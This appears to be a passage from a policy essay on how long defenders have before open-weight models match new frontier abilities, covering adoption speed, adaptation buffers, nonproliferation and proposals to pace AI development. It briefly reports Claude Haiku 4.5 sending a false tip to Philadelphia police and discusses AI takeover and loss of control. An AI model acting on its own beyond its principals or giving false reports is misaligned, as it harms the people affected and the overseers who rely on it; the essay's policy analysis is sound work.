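The same thing happened with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench and judged its overall ability to be on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

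*How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests to measure the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 matched 4.3 months later. The lag was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. It was probably shorter on the public tests because developers of open models train for them or fail to remove all of their questions from the training data. Developers may also train their models on problems that resemble the private tests, so the lag in ordinary work could be even longer.

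Other errors exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where small faults can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private mathematics tests, which may have raised its models' scores. Testers may also know less about how to get the best results from an open model. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% higher in mathematics when CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. AISI did not specially adapt its tests to open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

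The shorter estimates are probably too low, because models that score nearly the same on public tests have repeatedly shown larger gaps on private ones. For an ability that depends on long, independent work, six to ten months seems a better guess than three or four. For short hacking tasks, AISI's estimate of four to five months is harder to dismiss, because CAISI separately matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of the same four-month-old model.

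Comparing release dates also understates the lag when a developer withholds a model. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Outside defenders could benefit from those weeks only if someone told them what the model could do.

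### Looking forward instead of back

All of the measurements so far show how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. An official who has just learned of a dangerous ability instead needs to know how long open models will take to reach today's frontier.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if open and closed models improve at the same speed. If closed models lead by G points on some index and gain c points a year while open models gain o, the backward-looking lag is G ÷ c years and the forward-looking lag is G ÷ o years. For example, if the gap is 8 points and closed models gain 24 points a year while open models gain 16, the backward-looking lag is four months and the forward-looking lag is six. The latest backward-looking figure is also a poor guide to how long others will take to match a new closed model that is far ahead of the trend.

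Mythos Preview was such a jump. In July 2026, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's general index. Extending the trend for Chinese models suggested that one would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The trend for Moonshot alone suggested late December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement, with a range starting on 7 November.

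Moonshot may have been slightly faster than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and Fable 5.1 scores higher than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also matches Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, an open-weight model overtook Mythos Preview in general ability after just under seven months. It may not, because Raschka put Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at its release, well below scaling01's figure for the same model.

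In October, GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview in hacking, so the forward-looking lag for hacking had already passed six months. AISI also warned that its finding of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

### From a download to a home computer

Few people who can download the best open-weight models can run them at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of 88 top gaming graphics cards.

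Smaller models take longer to reach the same level. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500 matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. A model from the South Korean company LG scored 74% on graduate-level science questions in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The lag varied by test. Longterm Wiki, summarising Epoch AI's analysis, lists a lag of six or seven months on three of the measures and twelve months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

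This is Epoch AI's most recent figure for home hardware, but it is old by the field's standards. It also comes from tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation, not of long tasks such as breaking into a network. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in practice may be somewhat longer. The six to twelve months are counted from the frontier model's release, so they include the wait for open weights.

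A user who rents a server doesn't have to wait for a model that runs on a home computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented machines, and an attacker could do the same for a few dollars an hour per chip. But a company that rents out servers can ask who its customers are, notice suspicious activity and close an account. Nobody can do this once a model of the same ability runs on a home computer. The months before that happens are therefore of some use to investigators, but not to a company whose software attackers can already reach from a rented machine.

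### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Studies disagree about whether the lag is shrinking or growing. AISI found that it shrank for hacking between 2025 and mid-2026, while *How far behind are open models?* found that it had grown since DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025.

Restrictions on the sale of chips to China could lengthen the time others take to match a new ability, since Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. But these companies already train their models with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ operations to train V4 Pro, roughly a seventh of its (speculative) figure for GPT-5, the model that CAISI considered most similar in ability. Having less computing power may have delayed DeepSeek by some months, but it did not prevent the company from reaching a similar level of ability.

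American open-weight models limit how much even a complete halt to Chinese releases could lengthen the lag. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's measure, so without Chinese models the lag would have been about six months instead of three. Lengthening it further would require American companies to stop publishing weights as well.

Another approach is to limit distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using export-controlled Nvidia chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than on hacking. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so a rival training on Claude's answers would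 get few examples of such attacks. If this explanation is right, the filters that prevent direct misuse would also delay the spread of hacking ability.

This explanation is plausible for Kimi K3 but does not fit GLM-5.2, which CAISI found to be four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos Preview, prevents copying more reliably because rivals cannot train on answers they never see. They still learn that the ability is possible, which may encourage them to look for it.

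Someone who stole a model's files could match its abilities almost immediately, and could also remove its safeguards. Unless the thief published the files, everyone else would still have to wait, and measurements of open-weight models would not reveal the theft.

A developer can end the lag just as quickly by publishing a model's weights. Llama 3.1 matched the frontier on Epoch AI's index because Meta released the weights of a model that other companies would have kept private. If the most capable model were open-weight, the only time to prepare would be between the first outside tests and the release of the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

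## Does slow adoption add to the time?

A hospital that can download a powerful model today may take ten years to use it for anything important. If most of the harm from AI comes from organisations relying on it, people could have decades to respond, rather than just the few months it takes an open-weight model to match the frontier.

### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. In their account, a new AI method has little effect until developers build products with it, people decide to use those products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Narayanan's slides,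 also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list several of these limits, including unreliable products, the time users need to learn, safety concerns, and the slow reform of organisations, laws and norms.

For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they rearranged their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. According to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work IMF (2025) describes, the gains from steam were also slow and came only after 1830, because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

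Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes can do serious harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to test each improvement on real roads and could not safely expand the trials quickly. By contrast, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Epic, a medical records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether they will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

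Even a capable product may not replace workers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training as radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and that the reason does not seem to be any identified ability that AI lacks.

These examples are stronger evidence of a delay in a technology's benefits than of a delay in its use. Factories had electric power long before they were arranged well enough for it to make them much more productive, but it could electrocute workers from the start. A danger that begins with use could therefore arrive well before the economic gains.

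Rapid progress since 2025 has not changed the main prediction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years.

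However, they also ask how regulators could make drug testing faster, and they have founded a research organisation to study such obstacles. Electrification took 40 years, but a similar delay for AI is harder to rely on because many people are trying to shorten it, often for good reasons.

### Chatbots without permission

In the summer of 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people within a few years, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that they had looked at the most cautious users, but that the most aggressive ones would set the pace of adoption. To install a sepsis predictor, a hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its staff. A doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without any of these steps, and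 the hospital may not know.

The reply cites several surveys to show how far this had gone:

- 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.
- AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.
- 62% of programmers already used AI to help them write code.
- 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

The figure for doctors is probably too high for the profession as a whole. One of the reply's writers, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, thought it felt right, but the area isn't typical. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with a survey by the American Medical Association. A majority of the doctors surveyed reported using AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11%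 the year before. The two surveys asked different questions, so a doctor who checked a drug dose with ChatGPT might count in one and not the other. Still, a rise of one percentage point in a year is slower than the growth that the AI Futures Project described.

The rise among lawyers is also hard to interpret, because someone who tried a chatbot once and someone who drafts every contract with one may both count as users. The programming figure has better support, because the AI Futures Project also cites Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's statement that AI wrote 30% of the company's code, which measures how much work AI did rather than how many people had tried it.

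Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that "deployment is not diffusion", because people can have access to a model without using it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT (models that reason at length before they answer), fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

Their own example also shows how quickly use can change. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which decided for itself when to think at length, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Users did not have to learn anything or change their habits, because OpenAI had updated a product they already used. Once an organisation has adopted a chatbot, the supplier can replace the underlying model overnight. The years an organisation took to adopt its first model may therefore be a poor guide to how soon it will use the next one.

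### Trying AI and relying on it

The US Census Bureau has the most regular official figures on businesses' use of AI. Every two weeks it asks 200,000 businesses, from a group of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). At first the question covered only the production of goods and services. The share of businesses answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. The wider question could account for that jump even if no business changed its behaviour, so the earlier and later figures do not form one trend.

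On the broader question, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach half by the autumn of 2029. If it followed the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, with growth fastest around the middle, it would reach half near the end of 2028. Either way, it would take more than two years for half of businesses to make even some use of AI in a two-week period.

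Health care does not fit the prediction that safety-critical fields will be slowest to adopt AI. Kent Applied found that use in health care and social assistance rose from 18.1% to 27.6% over the same months, and was above the average for all businesses at both dates. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that a clinic counts as a user even if it only uses AI to transcribe notes. But a clinic that is cautious about using AI for diagnosis can still adopt it for notes, and its staff can then find other uses for it.

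Another survey found much higher use of AI but little reliance on it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms actively used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%.

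The Census Bureau's results on jobs are similar. Tabarrok notes that in its survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. By these measures, far more American businesses had tried AI than depended on it. But both surveys date from early 2026 or before, and a question about a firm's total employment can miss changes in who it hires.

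Hours of use can also understate AI's influence. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replied that a single session could produce a government's tariff policy. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, people noticed that popular chatbots suggested a similar formula. The government denied having used AI, so the similarity is not evidence that it did. But one official who follows a chatbot's advice for an afternoon can still affect millions of people.

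### Which dangers wait for adoption

Slow adoption does delay job losses. An employer who wants to replace staff with AI has to find out which tasks it does well, arrange for somebody to check the results, and decide how to handle mistakes. The years this takes give a government more time to respond, and it can follow adoption in surveys published every two weeks. The argument from early detection is therefore strongest for job losses. Even so, adoption may be faster than in the past. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that new companies and countries with few rules might adopt AI quickly and then out-compete the cautious. That competition may leave a firm that would have waited ten years with only three.

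Dependence on AI also builds slowly, but it is harder to see. An organisation that stops training junior staff may not discover for years that nobody can do the work without AI. Suppliers also update their models, so an organisation can come to depend on a system it never tested. In July 2025 the social network X released an untested update of its built-in chatbot, Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler". X took it down briefly, and when it returned, millions of people carried on asking it factual questions, according to the AI Futures Project.

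Misuse needs only a few users. An attacker can use AI against a water plant that has never bought an AI product, so the three quarters of American businesses that do not use AI are not protected by their own caution. For misuse, the relevant delay is the open-weight lag. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. This is literally true of misuse, because an attacker has to use the model, but the attacker does not have to wait for a regulator, a procurement office or a works council.

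Attackers have to learn their tools, and AI errors can make an attack fail, just as they can make a diagnosis wrong. These obstacles may have protected people when hacking with AI took skill. But RAND found that people with no expertise can solve hard hacking exercises with AI agents, so they now offer much less protection.

Slow adoption by customers also gives little protection against an AI that is dangerous inside the company that built it. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to be among the most important users of their own models. Their staff are skilled at using AI, get each model first and face little regulation, so most of the usual obstacles to adoption are missing. (How much this can speed up AI research is a separate dispute.) The effects can also reach outside the company without any customer being involved, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia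 police.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, and an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. If a power company has never connected an AI to its controls, an AI in a distant data centre cannot simply start sending them commands. Not adopting AI therefore protects the company against an AI that acts only through the access people give it, but offers little protection against one that can break into the company's network.

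### When the defenders are slow

Slow adoption can even reduce the time available, because defending against AI usually requires organisations to change something. In the inequality L − D > R, slow adoption by ordinary businesses lengthens L for dangers such as job losses, but it lengthens R for misuse.

Suppose that the water plants' eight-month repair takes three months for writing new software and five for testing, approving and installing it. An AI that writes the software in a week cuts the repair to about five and a quarter months. If testers take one month to notice the ability and an open-weight model matches it six months after it first appears, the plants have five months before an attacker can use that model, which is possible on the day of its release. They therefore finish about a week late. A better AI programmer would hardly help, because nearly all of the remaining time goes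 on testing, approval and installation, which people do at their own speed.

Large institutions can be slow to adopt new technology even when the need is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Small organisations may be slower still. Willison reports October 2026 Census figures in which 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. These figures measure AI use rather than how well businesses are defended, but a small water company probably also has fewer people who could test and install an urgent repair.

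Some defences avoid slow adoption because one company can protect everybody. A browser's developer can send a fix to millions of computers without asking each owner to evaluate it, although attackers may still have a few days or weeks before everyone installs it. Adoption is slow when each organisation has its own equipment and has to decide for itself.

Narayanan favours faster adoption of AI, together with stronger institutions, and argues that trying to keep powerful models from spreading would make the eventual shock more sudden. Faster adoption would probably help defenders, but it would also shorten the time before AI affects jobs and organisations depend on it. A government that wants both the better defences and the extra time has to speed up some uses and delay others. For example, a water company could let AI search its control software for flaws this year but wait a decade before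 letting it run the pumps.

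## What can be done with the interval?

By most estimates, defenders have two to ten months before an open-weight model matches a new ability, minus any delay in detecting that ability. Some policy researchers would use that time to repair whatever the ability threatens. Others would rather stop the ability from spreading at all. In 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies instead proposed slowing the arrival of new abilities.

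### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner shares most of the concerns of people who want strict controls on powerful models. Toner agrees that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a biological weapon, that some people will try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. Toner rejects only the conclusion that governments must therefore indefinitely keep such models from spreading.

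The best models keep getting more expensive to train, while the cost of training a model with any given ability falls. A government that wants to follow the frontier can therefore keep watching the largest clusters, because the most capable models will continue to come from them. Denying terrorists one particular ability, such as engineering smallpox in a garage, is harder. Training a model with that ability requires the largest clusters at first but soon takes only much smaller ones, and terrorists can use such a model even if better ones exist elsewhere.

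Toner illustrates this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors only have to watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Every year the controls become more intrusive and less effective. At the rates Pilz and colleagues reported, within six years AI inspectors would have to watch everyone who could afford a new car.

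Toner instead proposes treating the time before an ability spreads as an adaptation buffer, in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee the ability, which may be before any model has it. In that case, a good forecast makes the detection delay, D, negative in the inequality L − D > R. With a lag of six months, for example, the water plants could finish their eight-month repair in time if the forecast came more than two months before the ability existed.

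For cyber defence, Toner suggests a very large effort to teach critical infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face and help them rework their security. Governments could encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best available models, so that ordinary security software includes new hacking capabilities before attackers have them. Governments could also plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

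To defend against biological attacks, suppliers could screen people who order DNA and other key materials. Researchers could work on vaccines that each protect against many pathogens, and governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and build factories that can increase production quickly. Toner isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas as sketches, but they show that much of the work does not involve AI.

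People can lengthen a buffer by making it start earlier or end later. Better forecasts make it start earlier, and they can come from trials that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that ability had already begun. Modest delays in a model's spread make the buffer end later. Toner approves of the usual pattern, in which companies keep frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later.

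Toner acknowledges that the strategy can fail. Several threats might arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. Critical infrastructure might be too difficult to overhaul in time. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer unless someone had foreseen it.

The strategy also does not solve the problem of AI takeover. Societies have long experience of adapting to people misusing dangerous tools, but no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

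### The case for nonproliferation

Toner was replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, who want governments to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and small pariah states. They propose three kinds of control:

- **Compute security.** Governments would know where advanced chips are, by monitoring shipments, tracking inventories and building location features into the chips, and would stop smuggling to dangerous groups.
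- **Information security.** Developers would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft.
- **AI security.** Companies would detect and refuse malicious requests, much as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI to nuclear weapons but draw the opposite lesson. They argue that securing uranium allowed states to enforce rules, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of bombs, and that AI chips now have similar strategic importance. They expect great powers to threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, but argue that all of them still have an interest in keeping powerful AI from terrorists.

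The best reason to prefer nonproliferation is that adaptation is never complete. An attacker needs only one unrepaired water plant. For some engineered viruses, there may be no good defence within a year, however well governments use the time. A control that delayed the ability to make such viruses by even two years would be very valuable.

It is much harder to see how the controls could last. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves class coordination among countries and checks on the disposal of obsolete chips as "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have no clear test of success. Obsolete chips matter because an ability that once needed the newest hardware will later run on old hardware. The controls also do little about a company that chooses to publish its model's weights, unless governments forbid it.

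Toner does not object to any of the three controls as part of a broader strategy. Export controls can't prevent somebody from running eight chips in a basement, but they can realistically reduce how many organisations build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Toner also finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want less than they first seemed to. They would delay open releases by a year or two, prevent the theft of frontier models and give defenders time to adapt.

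Toner has the better argument about the long term, because the price of a given AI capability has fallen too quickly for it to be practical to deny people access permanently. In the first year, however, adaptation depends on protecting the model's weights from theft, which is one of the controls that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

Critics of open-weight models don't necessarily want to ban them. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed an open letter about such models in the summer of 2026. In its reply, Anthropic warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

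### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to work out who should do what to help society adapt. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability while taking the ability's existence and spread as given. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions, which reduces warming, and building flood defences, which reduces the damage warming does.

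The framework follows a chain of events in which somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does.

Bernardi and colleagues consider, among other cases, a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. To avoid such attacks, governments could agree to help one another track and prosecute the attackers, and get better at detecting intruders before they strike. To defend against them, operators could use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software, and share information about attacks. To remedy the harm, hospitals could install backup power, cities could practise restarting the electricity grid, and compensation schemes could spread the cost.

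These measures differ in how much people have to know before they can start. A water company can't repair a flaw that nobody has found, so the repair has to wait for a specific warning. But a backup generator works whether a blackout comes from an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary hacker or a storm. Measures like this can start years before anyone detects a dangerous ability, and they are still useful if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

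Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that AI creates or worsens.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure whether they work.

The measurements then feed into the next assessment of the risks. In this framework, a society is resilient if it has a strong capacity to go through the cycle. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, completed part of the cycle early. They expected AI to become good at finding software flaws, so they funded work to harden infrastructure.

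Carrying out the responses may be the slowest part. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. Testing new models faster would not help organisations that disagree about a danger, lack the money and staff to respond, or need other countries to act too.

The framework also covers a gradual loss of control, in which institutions increasingly hand important decisions to AI. Governments could limit automation in some roles, require human approval, and remove AI systems that make harmful decisions. These measures are suited to AI systems that people can still remove, so they do not contradict Toner's doubts about adapting to a takeover.

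### How long responses take

The water plants' eight-month repair is an invented figure, but real responses have left records of how long they took.

Software repairs are among the fastest responses. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be used by attackers. The count starts when a fix becomes available, so it excludes the time needed to find the flaw and write the fix. About 8% of the flaws were still unfixed after a year, and attackers can search for those.

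Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine against it that December. It took nearly another year to produce and distribute enough doses for half of the world's people to receive one. Developing the vaccine was fast only because researchers had worked for decades on the underlying methods. Nobody can design a vaccine for a particular engineered virus before knowing what the virus is, so Toner's suggestions of broad vaccines and factories that can quickly change what they produce are sensible uses of a buffer.

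A fairly simple rule, such as one on DNA screening, can take longer to establish than a vaccine takes to develop. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told officials to write screening standards. From late April 2025, the resulting framework was to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. In early May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

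Laws vary more in how long they take. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, but the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, though its duties took effect later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

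Encryption takes the longest to replace because nearly every connected device depends on it. NIST, the US standards agency, asked cryptographers in December 2016 for methods that would resist quantum computers, and published its first three standards in August 2024. Organisations then have to replace the old methods. In 2022 the White House set a 2035 target for federal agencies to finish most of that work.

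The table compares these times with an open-weight lag of six months. The last column shows how much lead time a response would need before an ability first exists if it is to finish before the ability becomes openly available.

| Response | Start and finish | Time taken | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching software | Fix available to half of the flaws repaired | 55 days | None |
| Producing a vaccine | COVID-19 genome to first authorisation | Just under 11 months | 5 months |
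| Passing a state law | SB 53 introduced to SB 53 in force | 12 months | 6 months |
| Screening DNA orders | Presidential order to planned start of the rule | 18 months | 12 months |
| Passing a European law | AI Act proposed to AI Act in force | 3 years 3 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Changing encryption standards | Call for new methods to first standards | 7 years 8 months | 7 years 2 months |

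Only patching can be done within six months. For everything else, people have to act on a forecast, or already have the law, factory or alternative method in place when the warning comes. These are single cases, and a bigger emergency might speed up the response, as it did for the vaccine. AI may also shorten the technical work, but not the months that agencies spend consulting the public or companies spend replacing equipment.

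A long response can also go out of date before it is finished. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so defenders don't have to start again. In 2025, NIST had chosen an additional method based on different mathematics, which is a useful precaution when a replacement takes most of a decade.

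### Proposals to slow the frontier

If most responses take longer than the interval, another option is to delay the abilities themselves. A company that does this alone risks falling behind its competitors, even if they would all prefer to go more slowly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories argued that the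 world might need more time and currently had no way to get it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further in September. In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to slow down together, calling this probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Later that month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for improving models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

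In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of its five principles is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, in which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent a process in which each AI builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. The outline would also require companies to assess risks, allow outside tests and admit independent evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases.

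Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians of very wide ranges and assume that companies apply the wait to every improvement, however small.

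| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, postponing the training run delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland considers slightly too low. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. The statistician Häggström is much more critical of the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous abilities. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, which is less time than any response in the table takes except patching.

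A delay at the leading companies does not automatically give the water plants longer to respond. Suppose a leading company would have developed the hacking ability in January and an open-weight developer in July. If the delay moves the leader's date to March and the open-weight developer carries on independently, the lag shrinks from six months to four. Plants that wait for the leader's tests before preparing would lose two months, though those that started because of a forecast would lose nothing. In practice, open-weight developers learn from the leaders' models, so their date would probably move too. A more certain benefit is that the leading company's staff get more time to examine a model before it helps to build the next one. That could help guard against an AI takeover, which Toner's strategy does not address.

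On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in control while still building smarter AI. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Developers would therefore prepare for a more capable model before building it, rather than hurrying to respond after discovering a new ability.

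Altman and Brockman suggest measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text (lower is better). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that companies can't directly compare the usual score, which is averaged per token, because Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict the same text equally well overall, but one divides it into 180 tokens and the other into 130, the first has a 28% lower average error per token. Measuring the error per character would remove this difference. A general score would still not show whether a model had become good at a specific task, such as hacking into water plants.

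Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Without these details, nobody can work out how much time the limits would gain.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Constantin (2026) had reported in September, in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, that Sacks preferred to discipline AI companies through product liability, which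 makes them pay for the harm their products cause.

The charge has some merit against compulsory tests and audits if lawmakers apply them to small companies. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would mostly restrict companies that train frontier models, including Amodei's own. Liability is also a weak substitute when the main worry is catastrophe, since a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. But Sacks is right that a law for frontier companies leaves out smaller models, which eventually bring an existing ability to most attackers.

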